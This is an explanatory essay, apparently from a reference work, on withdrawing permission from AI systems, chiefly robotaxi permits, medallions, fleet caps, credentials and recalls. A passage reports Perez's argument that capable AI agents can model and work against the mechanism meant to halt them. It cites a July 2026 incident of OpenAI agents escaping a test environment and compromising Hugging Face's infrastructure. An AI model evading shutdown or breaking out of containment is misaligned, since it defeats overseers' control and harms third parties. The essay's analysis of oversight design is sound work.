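# Revoking an AI system's permission to operate: permits, re-examination, credentials and recall

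## What it means to withdraw an AI system's permission to act

Withdrawing an AI system's permission to act means ending or narrowing what the system may do after a regulator, a business or a user has allowed it to operate. A transport agency can suspend a robotaxi company's permit. A bank can cancel the key that a customer's AI agent (an AI system that takes actions over several steps with limited human supervision) uses to access an account. The methods come from fields that developed separately, including transport licensing, product safety, computer security and the law of agency, and these fields use some of the same words in different senses.

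### The permissions behind one driverless taxi

To carry paying passengers in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, Waymo needs a permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put driverless cars on public roads and further authority from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge for rides. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the DMV judges whether the cars can drive safely, while the CPUC requires insurance and a passenger safety plan, which covers such things as how a rider identifies the right car and reaches a human during the trip. The two approvals can arrive months apart. The DMV cleared Waymo for new parts of Northern and Southern California on November 21, 2025, and the CPUC approved the matching expansion of Waymo's driverless passenger service on August 14, 2026.

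The individual car has no operating permit of its own, unlike a traditional taxi with a medallion, a numbered and often transferable permit that lets one vehicle work as a taxi in a city that limits the number of taxis. One permit covers any number of a company's vehicles, according to the CPUC's guidance for applicants, *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Drivered and Driverless Pilot and Phase I Deployment Programs* (2024). The company must still list each car by licence plate and vehicle identification number, register it as commercial, and report additions and removals within ten days. Each airport must also consent before a driverless taxi may serve it.

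The manufacturer tests whether the software can drive, with no examiner sitting in as one would with a learner. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules that the state finalised in April 2026, requires the manufacturer of an ordinary driverless car to complete 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads. The manufacturer must also describe its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use, and certify that its own tests have convinced it that the cars are safe. The resulting approval covers an operational design domain: the roads, places, speeds, hours and weather in which the system may drive. The manufacturer needs new approval to add an area, road type or vehicle model, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. A software update that changes none of the listed parameters does not require an amended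 application, so the program that drives the car today may differ from the one that the DMV reviewed.

The car also depends on credentials, meaning the passwords, keys, tokens or certificates that a computer service accepts as proof of identity or permission. The California DMV requires a link between each driverless car and remote staff, as well as defences against intruders and false control commands. In practice, the car and the company's servers have to prove their identities to each other before exchanging instructions. But a working credential is weak evidence of permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that a valid token may show which system is making a request without showing whether anyone with the right to do so has authorised that particular action. Every key in a taxi fleet may therefore still work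 after a suspension, while a car whose keys the company has cancelled may be entirely legal but unable to take a fare.

Finally, the passenger has an agreement with the company. Waymo requires account holders in California to be at least 18, and the CPUC lists enforcing the terms of service as one of the company's ways of keeping unaccompanied children out of its cars. Closing an account ends that customer's access without affecting the rest of the service.

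According to *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a decision proposed to the commission, existing rules make a company's CPUC authority to carry passengers lapse automatically when the DMV suspends or revokes its permit. The DMV's list of grounds for suspension does not mention the loss of CPUC authority. On the face of the rules, a company that lost only its right to carry passengers could go on driving empty cars.

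An AI agent that books travel or moves money has a similar stack of permissions, but usually without a public permit at the top. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the user to the organisation that deploys the agent, then to the agent, any further agents it starts, and the tools they call. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Withdrawing permission therefore tends to mean cancelling a credential or ending a delegation. Even after a delegation ends, apparent authority can leave the user bound to a third party who reasonably believes that it continues.

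### Who holds the licence

Today the permit holder is always a company or a person, never the AI system. California DMV (2026) listed Mercedes-Benz Research & Development North America, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox as the four holders of deployment permits on November 5, 2026. The CPUC accepts applications from individuals, partnerships and companies. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can likewise issue a notice of noncompliance against the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent.

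The permit holder does not have to own the car. In June 2023, Mercedes-Benz became the first company approved by the California DMV to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public (California DMV, 2023). If the DMV suspended that permit, a buyer would keep the car but could no longer lawfully use its automated mode on public roads, even if the buyer had driven faultlessly, because the permit belongs to the manufacturer. The manufacturer would have to tell every affected owner what had happened and why.

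The threat of withdrawal also cannot deter driving software as it can deter a human driver. A person who might lose a licence has a reason to slow down near a school, even if the threat is never carried out. Driving software has no livelihood to protect, so an engineer has to change it to make it brake earlier. Withdrawal therefore works by taking the system out of use, which prevents further harm, and by putting pressure on the company, which loses revenue and must spend money to win permission back.

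Perez points out that Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, but the scheme came from its managers and engineers, whom the law could punish. The company agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and courts sentenced two individuals to 40 and 84 months in prison. Perez argues that AI agents differ because a capable one can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act against it. He cites controlled experiments and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

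That evidence does not show that threatening to revoke an AI agent's licence would work. A threat deters only if its subject responds by complying rather than evading. If anything, Perez's point is a reason to place the means of withdrawal outside the system, so that withdrawal does not depend on the system's cooperation.

Suspending a robotaxi permit can remove every car that runs the same software, whereas taking a person's licence removes only one driver. This makes sense when the software is at fault, since other cars are likely to repeat the mistake. But suspension is also a broad measure that can disrupt many trips. As of September 2025, Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California Assembly. In August 2023, when cars from the robotaxi company Cruise were blocking emergency responders, the DMV's formal choices were suspension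 or revocation. It instead arranged with Cruise for a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The 2026 rules added formal measures short of suspension.

### Restriction, suspension, revocation, recall and shutdown

Suppose that a company's driverless taxis begin to misread temporary barriers and drive into lanes closed for roadworks.

Under a restriction, the permit stays in force but the regulator limits where, when or how the cars operate. It might keep them off freeways, as California did with Waymo in November 2026. The California DMV can also reduce the number of cars, shorten their hours or require a person on board. A suspension withdraws the permission temporarily, and the driverless service stops until the company shows that it has dealt with the barrier problem. Revocation ends the permission, so the company must apply again and show again that its cars are safe. In computer security, "revocation"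 has the narrower meaning of cancelling a credential before it expires.

A recall corrects the product and may leave the manufacturer's permit in force. The manufacturer reports the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and repairs the affected cars, often by sending them corrected software. While a recall of the driving system remains open, the DMV may immediately suspend the vehicles it covers, but the recall is not grounds for suspending any others.

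Shutdown is the technical act of making the system stop. Remote staff might halt the taxis heading for the roadworks before any regulator has heard of the problem, and doing so would not change anyone's legal permission. Conversely, a suspension order does not stop a car until somebody acts on it. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo cars stopped on the roads after traffic signals failed, although no agency had withdrawn their permission to operate. Stopping can itself be dangerous or disruptive. California asks manufacturers to explain how a failing car will move clear of traffic, as far as practicable, and come to a controlled stop.

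Official language is looser than these definitions. The California Assembly writes in one passage that the DMV revoked Cruise's permit in October 2023 and in another that it suspended it. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, a public table, lists Cruise's passenger permits as suspended. California's regulation also blurs the distinction, since it requires the DMV to lift a revocation once the company has addressed the deficiencies. The distinction is still useful because it determines whether the holder must answer the complaint, as after a suspension, or start again, as after a revocation in the strict sense. The result for the business may be the same either way, since Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver.

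Permission can also lapse without a finding of fault. A company must renew its CPUC carrier permit every three years, whereas a DMV deployment permit has no expiry date and lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up. An expiry date means the holder must act to keep the permission, rather than the regulator having to act to end it.

### Five questions about any withdrawal

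Perez treats stopping a machine as a legal practice as well as an engineering problem. He asks what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop, and whose knowledge counts. He also finds that current AI rules barely address the conditions for restarting. Withdrawing a permission can be divided into five questions: what triggers the withdrawal, who decides, whom or what it binds, how it is carried out, and how the holder can regain permission.

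California's DMV can suspend a permit immediately over an imminent hazard or a false statement about safety, but it gives 30 days' notice for a lesser breach, such as a late reply to a request for information. The decision belongs to the state. When San Diego's transit agency objected in 2026 that stalled Waymo cars might block its trolley tracks, and that cities should have a say over the service, CPUC staff ruled both points outside their review and noted that road safety was the DMV's responsibility.

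The order requires the manufacturer to take the affected cars out of driverless service. To resume that service, the manufacturer must explain how it has corrected the deficiencies and satisfy the DMV. Permission to carry passengers must be restored separately. Baker notes that a 2018 decision requires the CPUC to determine whether service can safely resume, while a 2020 decision requires only that the CPUC permit not be reinstated before the DMV's.

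Withdrawal can fail for different reasons in different systems. Perez had two language models code incidents from a public database of AI harms, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, in that nobody had clear authority to intervene. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly technical. A new licensing power would help where authority is missing but do little about the technical gaps.

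The table gives typical answers for five methods.

| Method | Trigger | Who decides | Whom or what it binds | How it takes effect | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medallion | Breach of taxi rules | City taxi regulator | The medallion's owner and one vehicle | The owner takes the vehicle out of taxi service | The regulator lifts the suspension, or the owner obtains another medallion |
| Operating permit | Unsafe operation, false information or breach of conditions | Licensing agency | The company and the fleet under its permit | The company stops or limits the service | The company proves a fix or applies again |
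| Re-examination | Doubt about competence, or a major change | Licensing agency | The system under test and its operator | The operator supplies new test results; failure can cost it the permit | The system passes |
| Credential | Theft, misuse or the end of a task | The issuer or the service that accepts it | Whoever presents the credential | Services refuse access | The issuer grants a new credential |
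| Recall | Safety defect or breach of product rules | Manufacturer or product regulator | Products already supplied | Repair, update, return or disabling | The manufacturer completes the remedy |

Permits and credentials differ most in how their withdrawal takes effect. Suspending a permit relies on the company to obey, with penalties if it does not. Carriers regulated by the CPUC can face fines, impounded vehicles and imprisonment. Cancelling a credential works without the holder's cooperation, provided that the service receiving the credential checks whether it is still valid.

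## Taxi medallions: one transferable permit per vehicle

A taxi medallion is a publicly visible permit to operate one cab. In New York, it is a numbered plate that the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) issues for the cab's hood. When the TLC withdraws the permit, the owner has to return the plate.

### Owner, car and driver

The permission to operate a taxi is a taxicab licence, and the plate is only evidence of it. The TLC's current medallion rules define the licence as authority to own and operate a designated vehicle as a taxi. It lasts for up to two years and costs $550 a year. An owner who buys a new car can move the medallion onto it for $50 if the TLC approves, so the permit covers one car at a time, but the owner can keep it when replacing the car.

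The city limits the number of medallions. A newcomer must buy one from an existing owner or wait for the city to sell more, and this scarcity pushes the price far above the fee. Medallions once worth more than $1 million now sell for around $100,000, according to *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026).

New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) checks the owner, the car and the driver separately. The owner must give fingerprints and show good character. The car must be inspected every four months. If it misses an inspection, the TLC suspends the owner's licence at once and may revoke it after 120 days. The driver needs a personal licence and will probably lose it for tampering with the meter. An owner can show the TLC diligence by having warned drivers that tampering would also end their lease. Another driver can then use the same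 medallion.

Owners may also appoint an agent to run their cabs. Under the TLC's *Taxicab Agent Rules* (2023), the agent needs a separate licence and a $50,000 bond. A suspended agent may keep running its existing cabs but may not take on new ones, and it must tell the owners within five business days that they can end their contracts. These provisions are hard to reconcile with the medallion rules, which forbid an owner to keep using an agent once the TLC has given notice of the suspension.

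### Losing a medallion for misconduct

Some offences carry a fixed penalty. An owner who tries to bribe a TLC employee faces a fine of up to $10,000 for each medallion involved and "mandatory divestiture", which means giving up every taxicab licence they hold. Disguising one car as another to avoid an inspection has the same result. Using a cab to facilitate sex trafficking brings a $10,000 fine and revocation. For fraud, threats or using the cab for an unlawful purpose, the penalty can be a fine, a suspension of 30 or 60 days, or revocation. Some amounts may change. *Proposed Rule Change* (2026), a public comment by a representative who defends TLC licensees, responds to a TLC proposal to reduce drivers' penalties.

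The TLC can seek revocation for any other breach of its rules if its chairperson decides that leaving the licence in force would threaten public health, safety or welfare. Under the TLC's *Procedures Relating to Enforcement* (2023), a judge at the city's Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings hears these cases. The judge recommends an outcome, which the chairperson may accept, modify or reject. The holder can then appeal to the other commissioners, who need at least five votes to change the decision. In an emergency, the chairperson can suspend a licence before any hearing.

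The owner must surrender the medallion within 48 hours of notice of a suspension or revocation. The penalty for keeping it is only $200 or $300, but a cab operating without a valid licence can be seized and possibly forfeited. A medallion the owner has kept still looks genuine, much as an uncancelled key still opens an account, so the TLC also publishes a list of valid medallions.

Withdrawing a medallion can affect drivers who did nothing wrong. Owners may lease a cab to drivers, or lease only the medallion to a driver who supplies the car. Nobody may use a suspended licence, so the owner loses income and the driver can no longer work in that cab. A driver who leased only the medallion may still have car payments to make but cannot use the car as a taxi.

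Lenders have more protection, because a medallion can serve as security for a loan. A lender that repossesses one must store it with the TLC and cannot simply start running a taxi. In a forced sale, the old owner's licence ends and the TLC issues a new licence to the buyer it approves, but the medallion remains valid. The sale raises money to repay the debt.

Once revocation proceedings begin, an owner needs the chairperson's written permission to transfer the licence, so the owner cannot simply sell it to avoid revocation. The chairperson can bar transfers to relatives or affiliated companies, and can withhold part of the sale price to cover later fines.

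### When a city has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Medallion owners have argued that a city takes their property when it lets in competitors and medallion prices collapse. Two federal appeals courts rejected that argument.

Minneapolis had sold transferable taxi licences for roughly $500, and owners resold them for as much as $19,000 to $25,000. In 2006 the city decided to issue 45 more each year and to lift the cap entirely in 2010. City staff expected existing licences to lose all their value. Holders of about 75 licences sued.

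Writing for the Eighth Circuit in *Minneapolis Taxi Owners Coalition, Inc. v. City of Minneapolis*, Judge Melloy (2009) accepted that the change had destroyed the licences' market value. But government can only take what the owner has a property right in, and existing law determines what that right includes. The owners could still use and transfer their licences. The ordinance had always allowed the city to issue more, so nobody had bought a guarantee of scarcity. Melloy likened the taxi licences to federal fishing licences, because each new licence reduced the value of those already issued. Federal peanut quotas were different because they guaranteed a minimum price and new quotas did not dilute the old ones. The owners' due process claim also failed, because it depended on the same property right, which they lacked.

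The weak point in this reasoning is that the owners lost the resale value of their licences either way. In 1991, after Chicago banned assignments, an Illinois court had treated a taxi licence and the right to assign it as protected property. Melloy conceded that the economic effect was harder to distinguish, since owners in both cities could no longer sell for large sums, but he declined to follow the Illinois court to the extent that it protected a price created by regulation. The Institute for Justice (2010), which represented a new taxi company in the litigation, announced that the US Supreme Court had declined to hear the case.

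In Chicago, taxi companies and firms that lent to them and insured them objected that the city had let ride-hailing services such as Uber compete under lighter rules. Judge Posner (2016) held for the Seventh Circuit in *Illinois Transportation Trade Association v. City of Chicago* that a medallion gives its owner a right to operate a taxi, but no right to keep out other kinds of transport. A licence to run a coffee shop, he wrote, does not let its holder stop a tea shop from opening. He also rejected the complaint about unequal rules, because a passenger who hails a stranger's cab needs protections that an app can supply by contract. The companion case, *Joe Sanfelippo Cabs, Inc. v. City of Milwaukee*, raised the same question about newcomers that included ordinary taxi companies, and the court again sided with the city.

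Posner added that the owners' claim would have had merit if Chicago had confiscated the medallions. The remark was not needed to decide the case, and it does not address confiscation from an owner who has broken the rules. Melloy likewise did not apply Minnesota cases that had found property rights in a licence, because they concerned complete revocation.

Neither court decided whether an owner who loses a medallion for misconduct can demand payment. Such a claim looks weak because, if existing rules define the property, a New York owner's medallion was always subject to the rules on revocation. The owner can insist on a fair procedure, but would be asking the city to buy back a medallion after breaking the conditions attached to it. The city would have a much weaker case if it cancelled the medallions of blameless owners to make room for robotaxis, and Posner's remark would help those owners.

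### A fleet of 1,000 cars

When each vehicle has its own permit, a city can take one cab off the road without affecting the rest. This helps little when every car in a fleet runs the same faulty software.

Suppose a company has 1,000 driverless taxis, each with its own numbered permit. The software misreads one layout of roadworks barriers in three of every thousand encounters, and each car meets that layout once a month. The city should expect about three errors in the first month, most likely by three different cars.

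The city could withdraw those three permits. But the other 997 cars have the same fault and have avoided errors only by luck, so the expected number of errors next month falls only from 3 to 2.99. It does not fall at all if the remaining cars take over the missing trips. If the city kept removing every car that made an error, and the company neither replaced those cars nor fixed the software, halving the expected number of monthly errors would take about 19 years.

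Keeping all 1,000 cars away from roadworks stops these errors immediately but loses more trips than removing three cars. If each car makes 20 trips a day and one trip in ten has to pass through roadworks, removing three cars loses 60 trips a day, the restriction loses 2,000 and a full suspension loses 20,000. Cutting the fleet by half, which the California DMV can do, would lose 10,000 trips and still leave half of the errors. For this fault the restriction is clearly the best choice if the company can give its cars the locations of roadworks. If it cannot, the city has to restrict a wider class of roads.

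California's freeway ban on Waymo was a restriction of this kind and covered the whole fleet. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the DMV called the cars' driving in work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

Withdrawing three permits is the right response when the fault is in those three cars, such as a misaligned sensor or worn brakes. Records for each vehicle help to distinguish such faults from faults in shared software. If there were nine errors instead of three, shared software was to blame and the cars covered similar routes, there would be about a 96% chance that nine different cars had made them. If three cars made all nine, an inspector should look first at those cars and the streets they use. A city needs a number on each vehicle for this comparison, not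 a separate permit for each. California already gets the numbers by requiring companies to list their cars.

### Counting and capping robotaxis

A cap on vehicles is better suited to problems that grow with fleet size, such as congestion, blocked streets and lost work for taxi drivers. By December 2026, several governments had adopted or proposed caps, often set for each company.

Nevada's ceilings on robotaxi fleets vary widely. On August 19, 2026, Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, reported that the regulator had limited Tesla to 10 cars, capped their speed at 45 miles per hour and barred airport pickups. Two days later, Dnistran, in *Nevada Opens The Door To Thousands Of Paid Robotaxis*, reported new permits for paid rides in the county that includes Las Vegas, allowing up to 5,000 cars from Tesla, 1,000 from Waymo and 1,000 from Uber over the next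 12 months. Tesla said it would be satisfied with up to 2,500 in the first year, so the new ceiling does little to restrict it.

The Nevada permits also show how counting by company can miss software that runs under more than one company's permit. Uber plans to use cars from Zoox and Motional, while Zoox has its own permit for 100 vehicles. If Nevada suspended only Zoox's permit over a fault in its driving system, the suspension might not cover the Zoox cars operating under Uber's permit. The regulator would have to act against both companies or write an order that applies to the software itself.

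In Washington, DC, a bill revised on November 9, 2026 would allow 200 vehicles per operator (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). A London Assembly committee wants to go further towards local control by having Transport for London, the city's transport authority, issue and withdraw robotaxi permits and set fleet limits (EconoTimes, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*).

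New York's 2025 permit let Waymo test only eight cars, with trained drivers at the wheel, and city rules did not allow the company to carry paying passengers, according to amNewYork's *Hochul’s self-driving for-hire AV pilot program draws anxiety from NYC groups, pols* (2026). A state bill would have put self-driving vehicles in the city under Taxi and Limousine Commission licensing, but it never left committee, according to The Independent's *Robotaxis could be coming to New York City*.

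In August 2026, Seoul raised the number of late-night autonomous taxis in the Gangnam district from seven to 19. One operator went from five to 13 and the other from two to six, according to The Straits Times' *Seoul to triple late-night autonomous taxis in Gangnam* (2026). The city will consult the taxi industry before adding more, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul doubles late-night autonomous taxi fleet in Gangnam* (2026). This gives existing taxi businesses a say in the size of the fleet, whether or not the new cars are safe.

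South Korea is finding that permits for individual vehicles take a lot of staff time. It expects 3,000 autonomous vehicles in 2027, the most that can be deployed according to a ministry official cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea faces critical two-year window to close autonomous driving gap*. The agency that checks temporary permits had only just increased its safety verification staff from two to five, or one for every 600 of those vehicles. The ministry therefore plans a simpler procedure for cars with identical specifications, according to The Korea Times' *Gwangju to launch real-road autonomous car trial* (2026). This makes sense because an examiner learns little from checking the same design hundreds of times. By the same logic, a fault in the design should call into question every permit that relied on it.

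China reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi licences nationwide after more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stalled on the streets of Wuhan on March 31, 2026. Companies could therefore not add cars, start test projects or enter another city, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The same sources said that Baidu's Wuhan service was suspended during the investigation. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the account and that two rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally.

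Suspending Baidu in Wuhan took the failed cars off the road. The national freeze let other fleets keep running but stopped them from growing, much as New York lets a suspended taxi agent keep its existing cabs. A freeze limits the damage from an undiscovered fault, but it also holds back companies that may not share the fault. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after protests in Wuhan over taxi drivers' jobs, so the same power can be used for safety or to protect incumbents. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations resumed in July 2026, and *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that the autonomous driving company Momenta obtained a test licence in Shenzhen.

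### What a market in permits would add

A city that caps the number of permits could also let companies buy and sell them, as taxi owners do. The permits would then have a market price. If scarcity let each car earn an extra $10,000 a year and investors wanted a 10% return, they would pay about $100,000 for a permit they expected to keep forever. If they saw a 5% chance each year that the city would revoke it without compensation, they would pay about $67,000.

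The regulator could use the permit's price to gauge how tightly the cap was limiting supply, and a valuable permit would give its holder something to lose. A forced sale could also punish a bad operator without reducing the number of taxis, but it would not improve safety if the buyer ran the same faulty software. The regulator would therefore need a rule like New York's bar on sales to affiliates, applied to the technology as well as to the owner.

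The greater risk is that a company could borrow against permits that have a market price. At $100,000 each, permits for the 1,000-car fleet would be worth $100 million as collateral. A fleetwide revocation would then threaten the company's lenders as well as its revenue. The lenders would have good reason to press for a short suspension or a sale, even if the software needed a long time off the road.

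New York already helps taxi owners restructure their loans on easier terms through its Medallion Relief Program, and TLC's *Proposed Amendment of Rules Governing Medallion Relief Program* (2022) describes a guaranty to cover shortfalls on those loans. In October 2026, the hedge fund MarbleGate, which owns more than 2,000 medallions, joined the taxi drivers' union and Uber in asking the city and state for a drivers' health fund. Nessen and Khalifeh call the alliance unlikely. Popa's *New York City has defeated Waymo* (2026) attributes Waymo's exclusion from the city to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Robotaxi companies with tradable permits would have the same motive as taxi owners to keep out new competitors.

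A transferable permit may also give its holder a stronger legal position. In one of the Minnesota cases that Melloy discussed, the court had treated a liquor licence as property partly because its holder could transfer it. A city that wants to cap robotaxis without creating a new class of medallion owners can issue short-term, non-transferable permits and forbid holders from using them as security for loans. It can also state from the start that it may issue more permits or withdraw existing ones. Minneapolis won largely because it had never promised in its ordinance to keep the number of licences fixed.

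## Operating permits for driverless cars

California grants a company permission to run driverless cars in three stages. Since April 2026, it has also been able to withdraw that permission in steps.

### Three stages of permission

In California, a manufacturer starts with a permit to test its cars with a safety driver in the seat. It then needs a second permit to test with the seat empty, and a third, the deployment permit, to offer the cars to the public. Before 2026, a company could apply for a deployment permit without having held a testing permit, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get A Revised Regulatory Load* (2025). Manufacturers now have to complete the stages in order and drive 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,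 Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, and only six had received a permit to test without one (California Assembly).

Because the permits are issued in stages, the DMV can withdraw the later ones and leave the first in place. The company then loses its revenue but can still run cars on the road with a person at the wheel, and it would use those drives to gather evidence that it has fixed the fault.

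Deployment permits have also contained limits from the start. In 2021 the DMV let Cruise carry paying passengers in parts of San Francisco only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles per hour, while Waymo could drive at up to 65, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV approves use of autonomous vehicles for commercial service*. So the DMV could tailor a permit to a company's abilities when granting it. After that, under the rule before 2026, set out in the California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, it could only suspend or revoke the permit, and both stopped the whole service. The DMV normally had to give 30 days' notice, but it could act at once if it judged the vehicles unsafe.

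### Pony.ai and Cruise under the old rule

The DMV used these powers against only two companies before 2026.

In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators traced the crash to tiny rounding errors that could falsely indicate to a diagnostic program that the car was in the wrong place. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted that the three affected cars could stay in use.

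After this crash, the DMV issued a notice suspending Pony.ai's permit only for testing without a driver, although the California Assembly writes that the DMV revoked it. In May 2022, the DMV revoked the company's permit for testing with a driver because Pony.ai had failed to monitor its safety drivers' driving records. Pony.ai got that permit back at the end of 2022 but later moved its operations out of California. A federal regulator had been satisfied with a few lines of corrected code, but the DMV was also judging whether the company was fit to run a test programme, which the corrected code could not show.

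Regulators were more patient with Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, at first. In August 2023, days after the CPUC had allowed it to run a paid service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV negotiated the 50% cut in the fleet, which limited Cruise to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The DMV had no power to order this cut and could negotiate it only because it could threaten to suspend the entire permit. If Cruise had broken the agreement, the DMV would have been left with the full suspension it had been trying to avoid.

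On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Regulators usually want a driverless car to move out of traffic after a collision, but this one had failed to recognise that somebody was trapped beneath it.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24, effective immediately. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. The DMV used the word "suspended" in its own statement, so the Assembly's paper is wrong to describe the permit as revoked.

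The two main reasons the DMV gave were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said that Cruise had shown officials video of the collision and the first stop but not of the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shared the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials. It found that in three of those meetings a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and that the staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it. By this account, Cruise may not have hidden the video, but it knowingly left regulators with an incomplete account of the collision.

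Cruise could address the first complaint with a software update. The second was harder to fix because California's permits depend heavily on what the manufacturer certifies about its own cars. A regulator that cannot trust a company's account of one crash has little reason to trust its safety case. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days after the suspension. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024 and kept the technology for Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system. The suspension had no end date, and the DMV never needed to revoke the permits.

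### The enforcement powers of April 2026

San Francisco's transport agency, police department and fire department jointly supported powers to modify a permit over problems that might not warrant suspension, as an option between a friendly agreement and a shutdown (SFMTA, 2025). The regulations adopted on April 28, 2026 include such powers, along with several new ways for the DMV to learn of problems.

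| Measure | Trigger | Timing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police notice of noncompliance | An officer sees an apparent traffic violation | The company has 72 hours to pass it on, or 24 if urgent | The DMV learns of the violation; no fine follows |
| Demand for information | A suspected violation or hazard, or a credible report | A reasonable time, shorter if the danger may be imminent | The company hands over records |
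| Emergency geofence | A local emergency official marks out an area | The company must direct its fleet within two minutes | Cars leave the area or keep out |
| Restriction | A listed breach or a hazard | 30 days' notice, or immediate | The company operates within tighter limits |
| Suspension or revocation | A listed breach or a hazard | 30 days' notice, or immediate | The company stops the affected service |

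The police notices, which officers could begin issuing on July 1, 2026, look like traffic tickets but have less force. An officer who stops a driverless car leaves the notice with its registration papers, and the company forwards it to the DMV. The California Assembly observes that the rules specify no penalty, that nobody knows what the DMV will do with the notices it gets, and that the officer does not have to send the DMV a copy. Officers must send a copy if they issue a notice without stopping the car. After a traffic stop, therefore, the DMV may depend on the company to report its own violation. A company that withheld notices would risk its permit if the DMV found out.

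Demands for information are probably the stronger tool. The DMV can act on a credible report from the public, including one posted on a publicly accessible platform, and ask for video, coordinates and the version of the driving software. It can also ask the company to identify every other incident of the same type. Usually only the company can tell whether an error filmed from a passing car was a one-off or one that the fleet makes every week.

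The emergency geofence gives local officials a small power of their own to withdraw permission. Fire or police commanders can close an area to driverless cars for as long as they specify, without asking the California DMV. The DMV warns that a company whose cars ignore the closure may face restrictions or suspension. This power is much narrower than the say over the whole service that San Diego's transit agency wanted, but it covers the problem that started the trouble with Cruise.

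Next, the DMV can restrict operations by cutting the fleet's size or hours, or by ruling out particular areas, road types or weather. If it requires a test driver on board, the company is back at an earlier permit stage, at least for the roads concerned.

The DMV can act immediately in response to an imminent hazard or a false statement about safety. It can also do so when a manufacturer uses self-driving functions that it never disclosed or lets its system disable safety equipment required by federal law. For most other breaches, including lapsed insurance and misleading information, the DMV must first give 30 days' notice.

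A manufacturer has ten days to request a hearing to contest an ordinary order before the order takes effect. If the DMV has not reached a decision by the effective date, it must postpone the order. An immediate order stays in force while the manufacturer contests it. The manufacturer has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. At a hearing on a suspension, the manufacturer must show why the suspension should not continue. If the order was a revocation, the DMV can uphold it or reduce it to a suspension. The rules do not list the possible outcomes for a restriction, although restrictions are what the DMV is now most likely to impose. The DMV's director or one of the department's own officers or employees makes the decision.

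A more serious drafting flaw is in section 228.22(c), which allows an immediate restriction on a deployment permit when the manufacturer's "testing" poses an imminent hazard. The California DMV defines deployment as operation outside a testing programme, so a robotaxi carrying paying passengers is not testing. Read literally, the section would let the DMV immediately restrict a deployment permit only because of testing, which that permit does not cover.

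This hardly matters in emergencies, because section 228.24(b) allows an immediate restriction when deployment poses an imminent hazard. The mistake matters more in section 228.24(a)(7), the general ground for acting on 30 days' notice, which also refers to testing that poses an "unreasonable risk". If a commercial fleet had a worrying but non-urgent fault and the company had broken no specific rule, the DMV would have to persuade a court that "testing" was a slip for "deployment". It would have a decent argument, since the clause would otherwise have almost no effect, but a company with a valuable service to defend would have good reason to dispute it.

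People who buy a car with a self-driving feature like Mercedes-Benz's can use the feature only while the manufacturer holds its permit, and the manufacturer must tell them this in advance. If the permit is suspended, the manufacturer must stop deploying affected cars with the feature enabled. Deployment means operation on public roads, so this duty seems to cover cars already sold. The manufacturer would presumably comply by switching the feature off remotely. It should be able to do this, because California already requires it to keep the feature from operating on public roads until the owner's car has the latest validated updates.

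### Waymo's removal from the freeways

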